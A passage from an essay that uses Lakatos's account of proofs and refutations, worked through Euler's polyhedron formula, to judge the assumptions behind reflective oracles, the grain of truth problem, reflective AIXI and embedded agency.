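| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| "Urchin", a star polyhedron whose faces are 12 five-pointed stars | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
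| The same urchin, with each visible triangle counted as a face | 32 | 90 | 60 | 2 |
| "Crested cube", a small cube standing in the middle of a larger one's top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these counterexamples come from nature. Simon Lhuilier, who published the hollow cube in 1812–13, got the idea from a mineral collection in which some crystals enclosed others.

One pupil argues that a single counterexample refutes the conjecture, so the class should surrender and scrap both the conjecture and its proof. The Teacher agrees that the conjecture is false but keeps the proof, because its lemmas may still show which shapes obey the formula and why.

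### Monster-barring

Delta, the conjecture's defender, denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron. He says that a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. When another pupil produces two tetrahedra that share an edge, Delta adds that exactly two polygons must meet at each edge, whereas four meet at the shared edge. He excludes the urchin by requiring that the edges of a polygon meet only at its vertices, which rules out five-pointed stars. He excludes the picture frame by requiring that through any point in space there is a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Any plane through a point in the frame's tunnel cuts the frame in two separate polygons.

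This is monster-barring, which means rejecting a counterexample by redefining the concept to exclude it. Ernest de Jonquières did this in 1890, when he used the condition about planes against Lhuilier's frame. Lakatos points out that the condition also excludes some dented polyhedra that satisfy the formula.

An exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. That would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate, though at least one nineteenth-century author proposed a similar definition. The Teacher rejects monster-barring because it can eliminate any counterexample, and because each redefinition is made only to exclude the latest one. Delta never asks which step of the proof fails for the picture frame.

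### Exception-barring and monster-adjustment

Beta accepts that the counterexamples are polyhedra and instead restricts the conjecture to a domain he thinks is safe, a method called exception-barring. At first he excludes the exceptions piecemeal, saying that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the Teacher reminds him of the joined tetrahedra, he adds "or multiple structure". The Teacher asks how he can know that the list is complete. The list is incomplete, because the crested cube has none of these features but still gives V − E + F = 3 instead of 2.

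Beta then makes a strategic withdrawal and claims the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The Teacher replies that this may be too cautious, and that it doesn't guarantee that all the exceptions have been excluded. An L-shaped block is not convex, but it has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Pushing one whole edge of a cube far enough inwards, so that its square cross-section becomes a dart, makes the cube non-convex but leaves all three counts the same, so convexity cannot be what makes the formula true. Beta chose convexity without examining the proof, which never uses it.

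Rho's method is monster-adjustment, which reinterprets the counterexample so that it becomes an example. He says that the urchin has no star-shaped faces, only 60 ordinary triangles, so its total is 2. Similarly, nineteenth-century authors explained away the crested cube by finding "hidden" edges that divide its ring-shaped face. Another pupil replies that both ways of counting are legitimate, and that the only reason to ignore the count with star-shaped faces is that it refutes the conjecture. The mathematician Louis Poinsot counted both ways. In 1809 he reported that the formula fails for the urchin, and in 1858 he wrote that it holds for every polyhedron, including star polyhedra.

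### Putting the broken step into the theorem

In the Teacher's own method, lemma-incorporation, the Teacher finds the step of the proof that a counterexample breaks and makes that step a condition of the theorem. A picture frame with a face removed cannot be stretched flat, because the frame can be inflated into a ring but not into a ball. So the Teacher calls a polyhedron simple if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. This condition also excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the urchin with star-shaped faces.

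The crested cube is simple, so it refutes the new theorem too. The lemma about diagonals fails for it because the top of the larger cube is a ring around the base of the smaller one, and a line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it in two. This line adds an edge but no face, so the total falls by one during the proof, which is why the crested cube has a total of 3 instead of 2.

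Beta expects the Teacher to require triangular faces, which would have excluded the ordinary cube. The Teacher instead requires only the assumption that failed, that any diagonal cuts a face in two, and calls faces with this property simply connected. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected. It covers the L-shaped block, which the restriction to convex shapes had excluded.

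The cylinder is a harder counterexample because it meets both conditions as written but gives V − E + F = 1. It can be stretched flat once its top is removed, and the condition that every diagonal cuts a face in two holds trivially, since a shape without vertices has no diagonals. Alpha, who had mocked Delta's redefinitions, now calls the cylinder a joke and then says that the proof had always assumed that diagonals exist. The other pupils accuse him of monster-barring. The method that emerges, which the class calls proofs and refutations, requires such hidden lemmas to be stated openly, but they must come from the proof. Otherwise, as one pupil points out, the class could exclude the cylinder by requiring at least 17 edges, which would exclude the cube too.

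*Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Currie, 1979), a review of the book version, describes another of Lakatos's cases. Cauchy claimed that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous. A simple counterexample is the sequence x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, whose limit is 0 for every x below 1 but 1 at x = 1. Niels Henrik Abel responded to such cases with a strategic withdrawal, restricting the theorem to functions that can be written as power series, which leaves out many functions for which it holds.

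In 1847 Philipp Seidel examined the proof instead and found the condition it needed, now called uniform convergence. Roughly, a single stage of the sequence must be close enough to the limit at every point. In the example, x^n falls below 0.1 at n = 4 when x is 0.5, but only at n = 230 when x is 0.99. As x gets closer to 1, the n needed grows without limit.

### Explaining the cases left out

Adding conditions to a theorem makes it safer, but the theorem then covers fewer shapes. The pupil Omega complains that this could repeat Beta's mistake, and proposes replacing a refuted lemma with a better one, or looking for a deeper proof, instead of always adding a condition. The class had already replaced a lemma when it repaired the one about removing triangles. If the class had made the original lemma a condition, the theorem would have applied only to the tetrahedron.

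Zeta goes further and asks why the class cares only about shapes with a total of 2. The original problem was to find a relation between V, E and F for any polyhedron. His rule is to look for a deeper theorem that no longer has the old counterexamples as exceptions, and he finds one by gluing solids together:

1. Two ordinary solids have a combined total of 4.
2. Glue a face of one to a matching face of the other. The vertices and edges around the two faces merge in equal numbers, so these losses cancel. The two glued faces disappear, and the total falls to 2.
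3. Glue the solids together at a second pair of faces, as when two U-shaped blocks form a picture frame. Two more faces disappear, and the total is 0.

Each tunnel made in this way lowers the total by 2, and each ring-shaped face raises it by 1, as the crested cube showed. So a single surface with t tunnels and r ring-shaped faces, each with one hole, has V − E + F = 2 − 2t + r. This gives 0 for the mitred picture frame and 3 for the crested cube. A frame cut from a single board has ring-shaped faces at the front and back, so its total is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, which is why its 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces satisfy Euler's formula. If a solid has a cavity, we add the totals of its separate surfaces, so the hollow cube gives 2 + 2 = 4.

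### Concepts that a proof creates

Pi, who takes over the argument near the end, argues that the simple polyhedra include objects that were not among the polyhedra the class started with. One example is a globe with a political map on it, with borders as edges and countries as faces. Nobody before Cauchy would have called it a polyhedron, but if no country surrounds another, Cauchy's proof works on it unchanged. The proof doesn't rely on straight edges or flat faces, so the theorem applies to everything that can be stretched and divided in the way the proof requires.

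Pi calls a concept of this kind proof-generated, since the steps of a proof determine what falls under it. It excludes picture frames, which many people would call polyhedra, and includes globes, which few would. Other proofs generate other concepts. In Joseph Gergonne's proof, one looks into the solid through a transparent face, and the proof applies if all the edges and vertices are visible from there. Adrien-Marie Legendre's proof projects the solid from an inner point onto a sphere. Lakatos's pupils observe that these proofs establish different theorems about different objects, although mathematicians regarded them all as proofs of Euler's theorem.

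The class disagrees about what has happened to the word "polyhedron". Beta says it now names a more general and improved concept. Theta says it names a totally different one. Pi thinks the old problem has disappeared and new ones have taken its place, which he considers normal in a growing science.

### Stretching a concept is not a fault

Pi also reverses the earlier verdict on Delta. When Euler proposed his formula, he says, people used "polyhedron" for convex solids and a few mildly dented ones. For those, the conjecture was true and the proof had no gap. The critics widened the word to cover frames and nested cubes, helped by textbook definitions that were broader than their authors intended. Delta's growing list of conditions only spelled out what people had meant all along. (In a footnote, Lakatos concedes that this is tidier than the real history, since Kepler had described the urchin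 in 1619.)

Exception-barring openly narrows the claim, while monster-barring narrows the word, at least compared with the definition that let the counterexample in. Concept-stretching widens a concept to cover cases it did not cover before. Refutations are often made this way, and the dialogue does not treat it as a fault in itself. Pi holds that the picture frame contradicts Euler's formula only after someone has stretched "polyhedron" to include it. His fellow pupils reply that this kind of refutation is still worth far more than correcting a miscount, because without it nobody would have discovered what Cauchy's proof assumed. The proof would have seemed certain only because its users had too few shapes in mind.

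### Currie's objections

If knowledge grows by stretching concepts, we need to know when to stop. Currie objects that Lakatos gives no way to tell interesting stretching from stretching that is "merely vexatious". For example, one could stretch "polyhedron" to include continuous functions, then invent faces, edges and vertices for them and demand a formula. Lakatos's dialogue ends by distinguishing descriptive words such as "polyhedron", which may be stretched freely, from logical words such as "all" and "not", whose meanings stay fixed. Currie thinks this distinction helps to explain when a proof is valid but not when to stop adding new cases. He suspects that no general criterion exists. He suggests only that good stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, and admits that this is hardly satisfactory.

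He also objects that Lakatos dates the method of proofs and refutations to the 1840s, which leaves it unclear how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss worked without it. Seidel's discovery is a less clear example than it appears, because Lakatos himself argued in a later essay that Cauchy's theorem was true under an older theory of the continuum, in which the supposed counterexamples did not count. Seidel would then have reinterpreted Cauchy's proof within a new theory instead of finding a gap in the proof as Cauchy meant it.

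These objections weaken Lakatos's history, and any hope of a mechanical test, more than they weaken his comparison of the methods. Currie himself thinks Lakatos should have relied more on the merits of his rules and less on their agreement with history. The crested cube refutes the piecemeal list of exceptions, and the restriction to convex shapes leaves out the L-shaped block, no matter who noticed first. The rules can't decide every case, but they suggest what to ask about a changed definition.

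### Four questions for a changed definition

Lakatos gives rules and arguments rather than a checklist. The first three questions below restate demands made in the dialogue, and the last is an inference from it.

- **Did a proof show where to change it?** (Lakatos's own.) "Simply connected" passes, because it names the assumption that the crested cube breaks. "Convex" and "at least 17 edges" fail.
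- **Does the new theorem say more than the old one?** (Lakatos's own.) The answer depends on what the old words meant. If "polyhedron" already included picture frames, the theorem about simple polyhedra gives up some of the original claim. If it meant only the solids that Euler's contemporaries had in mind, the theorem keeps them all and adds globes. Someone who changes a definition therefore has to say which earlier meaning they are comparing it with.
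- **Are the excluded cases explained or merely dropped?** (Lakatos's own, from Zeta's rule.) Restricting the formula to simple polyhedra identifies the step at which the picture frame fails, and the formula with tunnels also explains why its total is 0. But the Teacher doesn't think that a theorem has to cover every case to be worth having, so an unexplained exclusion is a reason to keep working and not a refutation.
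- **Was the original question kept?** (Inferred.) Lakatos's characters are relaxed about this. Zeta says that one should always be prepared to replace the original problem while solving it, and his own general formula came from dropping the question of why some totals are 2. But a theorem about stretchable surfaces can keep the name of a theorem about solids, so a reader who wanted to know about solids has to check whether it still answers that question.

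## Judging the restrictions on agents and oracles

The reflective-oracle construction changes the original problem in several ways. The oracle may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold. The agents and their world share one oracle, and the class contains only strategies that a program can compute with that oracle. Some randomising strategies in the class have no deterministic counterpart. Payoffs must be computable, but the construction places no limit on the computation agents can use.

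Whether these changes are acceptable depends on which original problem one wants to solve. There are at least four: how an agent can predict another agent as capable as itself, whether a large class of strategies can contain its own best responses, why players arrive at the same equilibrium, and how to describe an agent that is smaller than its world.

### Random answers at the exact threshold

A critic could call this change monster-barring. The liar program is a counterexample to perfect prediction, and the new definition accepts any answer about the liar in the one case that causes the trouble. Without another reason for the change, it would be a patch for one awkward program, like Delta's conditions on polyhedra.

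But the diagonal argument does show which part of the definition has to be relaxed. Suppose a stricter definition lets the oracle randomise but requires it to return 0 whenever the program's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1 about the liar with threshold 0.5. The cases where the liar outputs 1 more or less than half the time fail as before. The remaining case, x = 0.5, fails only because the rule for ties requires x = 0, so deleting that rule is enough to remove the contradiction.

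The freedom cannot be any narrower, either. For every rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the liar that queries the oracle about p must output 1 with probability exactly p, so the oracle must return 1 with probability 1 − p. A general rule such as "flip a fair coin at every tie" would not work. At the threshold 0.5, the oracle must return 1 half the time for the liar, but about 29 per cent of the time for the program that calls the oracle twice.

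The oracle must also be free to answer with any probability at the threshold for the existence proof to work, because the proof's fixed-point theorem doesn't apply otherwise.

Even an oracle that randomises cannot report ties correctly, so it cannot always tell a caller whether a probability is exactly p or above p. Suppose it also answered whether a program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Let the program D query the oracle about itself, output 1 if the answer is yes, and flip a fair coin if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, D outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + y/2. If y is 0, this is exactly 1/2, so the oracle should have answered yes. If y is above 0, it is more than 1/2, so the oracle should never have answered yes.

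This makes the change a good case of lemma-incorporation, except that the diagonal argument does not determine which of its four premises to drop. Instead of allowing random answers, one could let the predictor stay silent on hard questions, make mistakes, or be out of reach of the programs it predicts. The reasons for choosing randomness come from the problem. A player has to move in every round, so it can't use a predictor that sometimes gives no answer, and a player inside the world needs access to the predictor. The proof shows exactly where to loosen the definition, but only after one has decided to allow random answers.

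The change also redefines prediction, since the oracle forecasts the probabilities of moves instead of the moves themselves. Game theory had already made this change when it allowed mixed strategies. If a program's output is certain, a query with the threshold 1/2 still gets the definite answer that the old predictor was supposed to give. The new definition still covers the liar as a legitimate program.

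### One oracle for everyone

The assumption of a shared oracle is much harder to defend. Wyeth and colleagues themselves call it "critical" and say it is hard to see how one could justify it for human players.

Players who use different oracles can wrongly predict each other's choices. In the coordination game described earlier, each player gets 1 if both choose heads, 1/2 if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. Suppose one player's oracle is of the kind that produces heads and the other's is of the kind that produces tails. Each oracle would be reflective if everybody used it. But here one player chooses heads and the other chooses tails. Both get nothing, though each was certain that the other would make the same choice.

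Learning does not generally fix this. Let O be Matcher's oracle in repeated Matching Pennies, and let F be a program that never halts. One can fix the answers about F in advance, so there is another reflective oracle, O′, that treats F as a strategy that plays, in each round, the side to which Matcher's dominant mixture gives the lower probability, or heads if the probabilities are equal. If an opponent with O′ uses this strategy, Matcher gives a probability of at most 1/2 to every move the opponent makes, so its forecasting error is at least 0.69 nats in every round. With a shared oracle, an opponent whose strategy had a prior weight of 1/1000 could cause a total expected error of at most 6.9 nats over all rounds.

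The best argument in favour treats the oracle as part of nature. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a program with access to the agent's own oracle can compute the laws of physics. On that view the players don't have to agree on an oracle, just as two engineers don't have to agree on the strength of gravity. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because gravity has only one right value, which anyone can check by experiment. Many different reflective oracles satisfy the definition, and each agent's reasoning would be just as good with another.

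Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption more plausible in some cases, such as self-prediction, where an agent uses the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. This requires no agreement with other agents. The researchers expect their convergence results to hold even if the environment doesn't use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the class, which includes every environment that an ordinary program can compute. However, self-prediction involves no second player of equal power, so it leaves out the problem that the oracle was meant to solve.

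They speculate about two more cases, the members of a common culture and the parts of a single mind. A designer could connect the parts of one mind to one device, so that case is at least easy to imagine, but the parts are then less like independent players. A culture fits the original problem better but is less like an oracle. It may settle which side of the road to drive on, whereas an oracle has to settle the right probabilities for infinitely many ties, including ties in games that nobody has yet played.

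A better reply than either uses the limit-computable oracle. The search that approximates this oracle is an ordinary program, so two agents that run the same search will approach the same oracle without communicating. They need to share only one finite text instead of an infinite table of answers. The weakness of this reply is that the agents must act before the search has settled. In the earlier example of a program that outputs 1 at its fifth step, an agent whose search has completed four levels may still be using the answer 0 while a faster agent is already using 1, and neither can tell whether its answer is final. So the agents share an oracle only in the limit, and at any given time they may hold different ones.

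By Lakatos's test, the proofs themselves require consistency but not a single oracle. Separate oracles would work if they answered consistently about one another. Wyeth and colleagues gave players different sets of actions and used one oracle that handles several types of symbol, because separate oracles for the different sets would have had to answer questions about each other. This solves the technical problem, but it also shows that the assumption is about agreement between players, which Kalai and Lehrer's players reached only by watching each other play.

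### Who chooses the oracle

Since every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle, whoever fixes the oracle also fixes the equilibrium.

The order in which the limit-computable search tries answers can decide the outcome of the coordination game, even if the person who wrote the search never considered that game. Suppose the two players' queries come first on the search's list. If the search tries the answer 0 before 1, both players choose tails. Their comparison programs then output 1 with probability 1/4, so no later test rejects the answer 0. If it tries 1 first, both choose heads and get twice as much.

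One can also choose the oracle deliberately. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, suggests that agents playing against copies of themselves would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle, although he had not yet studied the idea. Choosing the oracle this way would be reasonable for a designer who builds all the agents. But choosing an oracle because it leads to good outcomes assumes those outcomes, so it can't explain why independent players would reach them.

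### Counting only strategies that use the oracle

Some restriction on the class of strategies is unavoidable, since a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. A restriction can go wrong, as when Beta retreated to convex polyhedra because they looked safe, without asking what the proof used. In the reflective-oracle class, the proof uses each part of the restriction. Listing the programs makes a mixture possible, completion turns every program into a strategy, and oracle access keeps the mixture and the best responses in the class.

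Whichever reflective oracle one uses, the class also contains the most important strategies, which are all those that an ordinary program can compute to any desired precision. If real opponents are computable, the class contains every strategy they could use.

Outside this core, whether a strategy belongs to the class depends on the oracle, as the opponent with oracle O′ shows. For any oracle, some other oracle's class contains a strategy that the first oracle's class lacks, so none of these classes includes all the others.

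Wyeth and colleagues leave open how central reflective oracles are among all possible solutions to the grain of truth problem. If quite different classes also solved the problem, the reflective-oracle class would look like one convenient example among several. This would matter to someone who wanted to know what rational players must believe, but not to someone who only asked whether a large class that solves the problem exists.

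### Purity and computable payoffs

Nachbar defended purity by arguing that a randomising strategy is more complicated than its deterministic counterpart. In the reflective-oracle class, the reverse is true. The dissenter, the strategy that violates purity, has a program with no coin flip. A deterministic version would have to break ties by a fixed rule, and no oracle can do this for every program, as the liar shows.

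The origin of the failure of purity also counts in the definition's favour. Fallenstein and colleagues wrote the definition to let programs predict each other, and their paper does not discuss Nachbar's theorem. Purity fails because of a clause they needed for that purpose, whereas Delta added each of his clauses to exclude the latest counterexample.

A critic can still object that the class leaves out strategies that are easy to describe, such as "do what the dissenter does, but play heads at every tie". This strategy never randomises, and in round k it does the opposite of the k-th program if that program is deterministic, so it can't be on the list. It is no stranger than the dissenter, which is in the class, yet a player who holds the dominant mixture seriously considers only the dissenter as a possible opponent. The strategy is left out because no program can recognise all the ties,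 but that doesn't make the omission less odd as a description of somebody's beliefs.

The condition on payoffs is closer to exception-barring. Wyeth and colleagues say that assuming computable payoffs loses no significant generality, because a game with finitely many actions has only a finite table of payoffs. But Foster and Young's theorem is about payoffs drawn from a continuous range, which are almost never computable, so the condition excludes the cases the theorem covers.

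An excluded player can enter the class by rounding its payoffs, and it loses very little by doing so. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player rounds its own to nine decimal places and responds optimally to the rounded values. The rounded payoffs can be written as a finite text, so the player's strategy is in the class. Rounding changes each payoff by at most half a billionth, so the value the player gets is within a billionth of the greatest it could have had. In a repeated game, play then approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rounded game, which is an (ε + 10⁻⁹)-Nash equilibrium of the true game.

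Whether the original question remains depends on how strictly one defines "rational". Kalai and Lehrer's players optimise exactly, and Foster and Young's result still holds for players who optimise exactly with payoffs from a continuous range. Someone who accepts players that give up a billionth of their payoff can keep nearly all of Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion. This approach works for known repeated games, where each player only has to round its own table of payoffs.

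### Free computation

Ignoring the resources that agents need for computation is not a new restriction, since classical game theory does the same. Fallenstein and colleagues concede that the perfect Bayesian reasoner is unrealistic, but defend it as a first approximation to real agents that is easy to analyse and supports much work in statistics, economics and computer science.

An approximation has to resemble what real agents do as their resources grow, and Wyeth gives a reason to doubt that a single ideal does this. He points out that every agent in a world with limited computation is limited, so a theory of unlimited agents risks being a "theory of nothing". One can imagine giving the agents more and more computing power, but the result may depend on how fast their resources grow compared with those of their environment.

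In Matching Pennies between deterministic programs that know each other's code, the result can depend on which program has more computing time, even as both budgets grow without limit. If Matcher always has ten times as much computing time as Mismatcher, it can run Mismatcher's program to the end and choose the same side, so it wins every round. If Mismatcher has the advantage, it wins every round instead. If the budgets are equal, neither can count on finishing its simulation of the other, and each has to guess. The reflective oracle, with which both players win half the time, corresponds at best to the case where the budgets stay equal as they grow.

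Wyeth likewise considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, but he thinks the idealisation is unrealistic and that the theory will eventually have to move beyond it. In particular, he no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation, because an agent with AIXI's power never has to decide what is worth thinking about and has no use for a calculator or a notepad.

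### Results that nobody planned

When a definition changes only to escape one counterexample, there is no reason to expect it to be useful elsewhere. Reflective oracles have been useful elsewhere, most clearly in the result about limit-computability. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2015 existence proof suggested that the oracle's completed probabilities might lie outside the arithmetic hierarchy, which ranks problems by their distance from the computable. Surprisingly, one can choose an oracle on the first level above the computable.

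Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can call a reflective oracle, so they include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter report that, despite this larger set of hypotheses, reflective AIXI is limit-computable with a suitable oracle, while choosing AIXI's actions exactly may be a level harder. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because limit-computability gives it an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a current answer or run longer for a better one.

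The definition also proved useful beyond its original purpose. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced it in 2015, and in 2024 Wyeth and colleagues used it to construct the class of strategies that Self-AIXI had lacked.

These results are stronger evidence that the definition is natural than that it describes anything real. None of the theorems limits an anytime algorithm's error at a given moment, so its output could be wrong for as long as anyone runs it. The results also don't make it easier to justify assuming that agents with no prior connection share an oracle.

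### Three problems about players

Reflective oracles are a good solution to the problem of predicting an equally powerful agent, provided that both agents share an oracle. In Matching Pennies, both players can have at most a correct probability for the other's move, and a shared reflective oracle gives it to both. A hierarchy of increasingly strong oracles does not. The solution also keeps to Fallenstein and colleagues' original aim, because nobody has to list the players separately from the rest of the world. It does not extend to equally powerful agents with different oracles, as Matcher's opponent with O′ shows.

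The use of reflective oracles is easiest to defend as a solution to the grain of truth problem. The problem is whether a certain kind of class exists, and an imaginary oracle is as acceptable in an existence proof as an infinitely repeated game. The class is explicit, it contains every computable strategy, and each restriction on it is needed for some proof. It remains open whether its players could ever meet. Best responses to the dominant mixture usually need the oracle, so in a computable world the class would contain every possible opponent, but the theorem's Bayesian players generally could not exist.

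The construction less clearly explains why players reach the same equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that a rational player would begin at one. In their example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent has usually chosen rock in similar games. A Bayesian player would naturally choose paper, while classical theory expects an even mixture. They see no convincing reason for such a player to use an equilibrium strategy when strategies are private. With a grain of truth, learning explains equilibrium play, because play approaches an equilibrium as the players' forecasts improve.

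This explains why the players reach some equilibrium, but not which one. In the repeated coordination game, both players choosing heads every time is an equilibrium, as is both choosing tails every time, and the convergence theorem is consistent with either. The players' early forecasts depend on the dominant mixture, which depends in part on how the oracle completes programs that never halt. In a game played once, the players can't learn, so they coordinate entirely through the shared oracle.

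Still, assuming a shared oracle improves on the classical account, in which we have to assume separately for each game that the players expect the same equilibrium. The single assumption covers every game that programs with the oracle can play. But someone who doubted that players share expectations has no reason to accept that they share an oracle.

### An agent smaller than its world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the last problem by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

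Reflective oracles do well on the last point. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI is computationally more powerful than the environments it considers. An agent with a reflective oracle is the same kind of program as its environment, and other agents can include it among their hypotheses.

The lack of clear channels causes more trouble. An agent that chooses between actions needs to know what would happen if it took the action that it will not in fact take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and that searches for proofs about its own program. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this is worth more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5:

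1. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".
2. If S is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because its condition is false, and in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent's own logic can carry out step 2, so by Löb's theorem S is provable.

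The smallest example in the 2015 paper has the same form, with $20 and $15 instead of $10 and $5, and the agent takes the larger sum. It does so because the construction supplies a counterfactual world, a program that specifies the outcome of each action. Emmy's position is difficult because she lacks such a function from actions to outcomes. The oracle lets agents compare outcomes once they have this function, but it does not supply the function.

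The one-call agent is small in the sense that its program makes one oracle call and stops. A program that describes a large world can also be short, so the agent may be able to hold a true description of its whole environment. The agent could not run that description itself, but the oracle does so without adding to the agent's own computation. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy can't store even one hypothesis that is accurate in every detail, so she can't start from a collection of possible worlds and rule some out, as Bayes's rule requires. Agents with a reflective oracle do this, and their convergence theorems depend on the true world being in the collection.

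In November 2018, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether this disqualifies them. *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, responded to *Embedded World-Models*, a post in the same series as Demski and Garrabrant's paper. Nostalgebraist complained that theories of ideal rationality tend to take a set of practical strategies and add a rule that searches over the whole set, and that this rule is too powerful to belong to the set. Any agent we can build is a single member of the set, so it can't follow the rule or even approximate it. A very good chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every possible chess player and weights their advice by past success, but the good player does this without consulting anyone.

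A commenter replied that agents like AIXI can be embedded in uncomputable worlds, where they converge on Nash equilibria against each other. In the commenter's view, such agents are as embedded as real ones and differ only in the limits on their resources. nostalgebraist had already allowed that moving up to more powerful strategies might eventually reach a level where the rule belongs to its own set, but doubted that this would matter for our world. Reflective AIXI reaches that level because its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself, so this part of the complaint does not apply to it.

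After hearing of the results, nostalgebraist agreed that reflective AIXI is embedded in a true and important sense, and noted that it contradicts the series' claims that embedded agents have limited resources and do not reason by Bayes's rule. He then distinguished a theory that has consequences for agents as powerful as itself from one that has consequences for agents of any power. The theory of reflective AIXI explains why the reflective AIXI agent is well designed, but it can't explain whether a real robot is.

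Reflective AIXI is not an embedded agent by Demski and Garrabrant's list, which includes being smaller than the environment, and the commenter's view holds only for someone who drops that item. Wyeth argues for treating the items separately, because some problems of embedded agents have nothing to do with limited computation. He discusses a robot that cleans a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI treats its own actions as choices and never predicts them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions along with its observations can learn what radiation does to it.

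Wyeth's results in this direction are provisional. His post includes a theorem that an agent nearly certain to go on choosing well will come close to the best possible plan, but he has since marked the theorem as broken. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improving itself, because its computation is unlimited. An agent that already gets exact answers without effort has no reason to become a better reasoner, so the model leaves out one of the abilities on Demski and Garrabrant's list.
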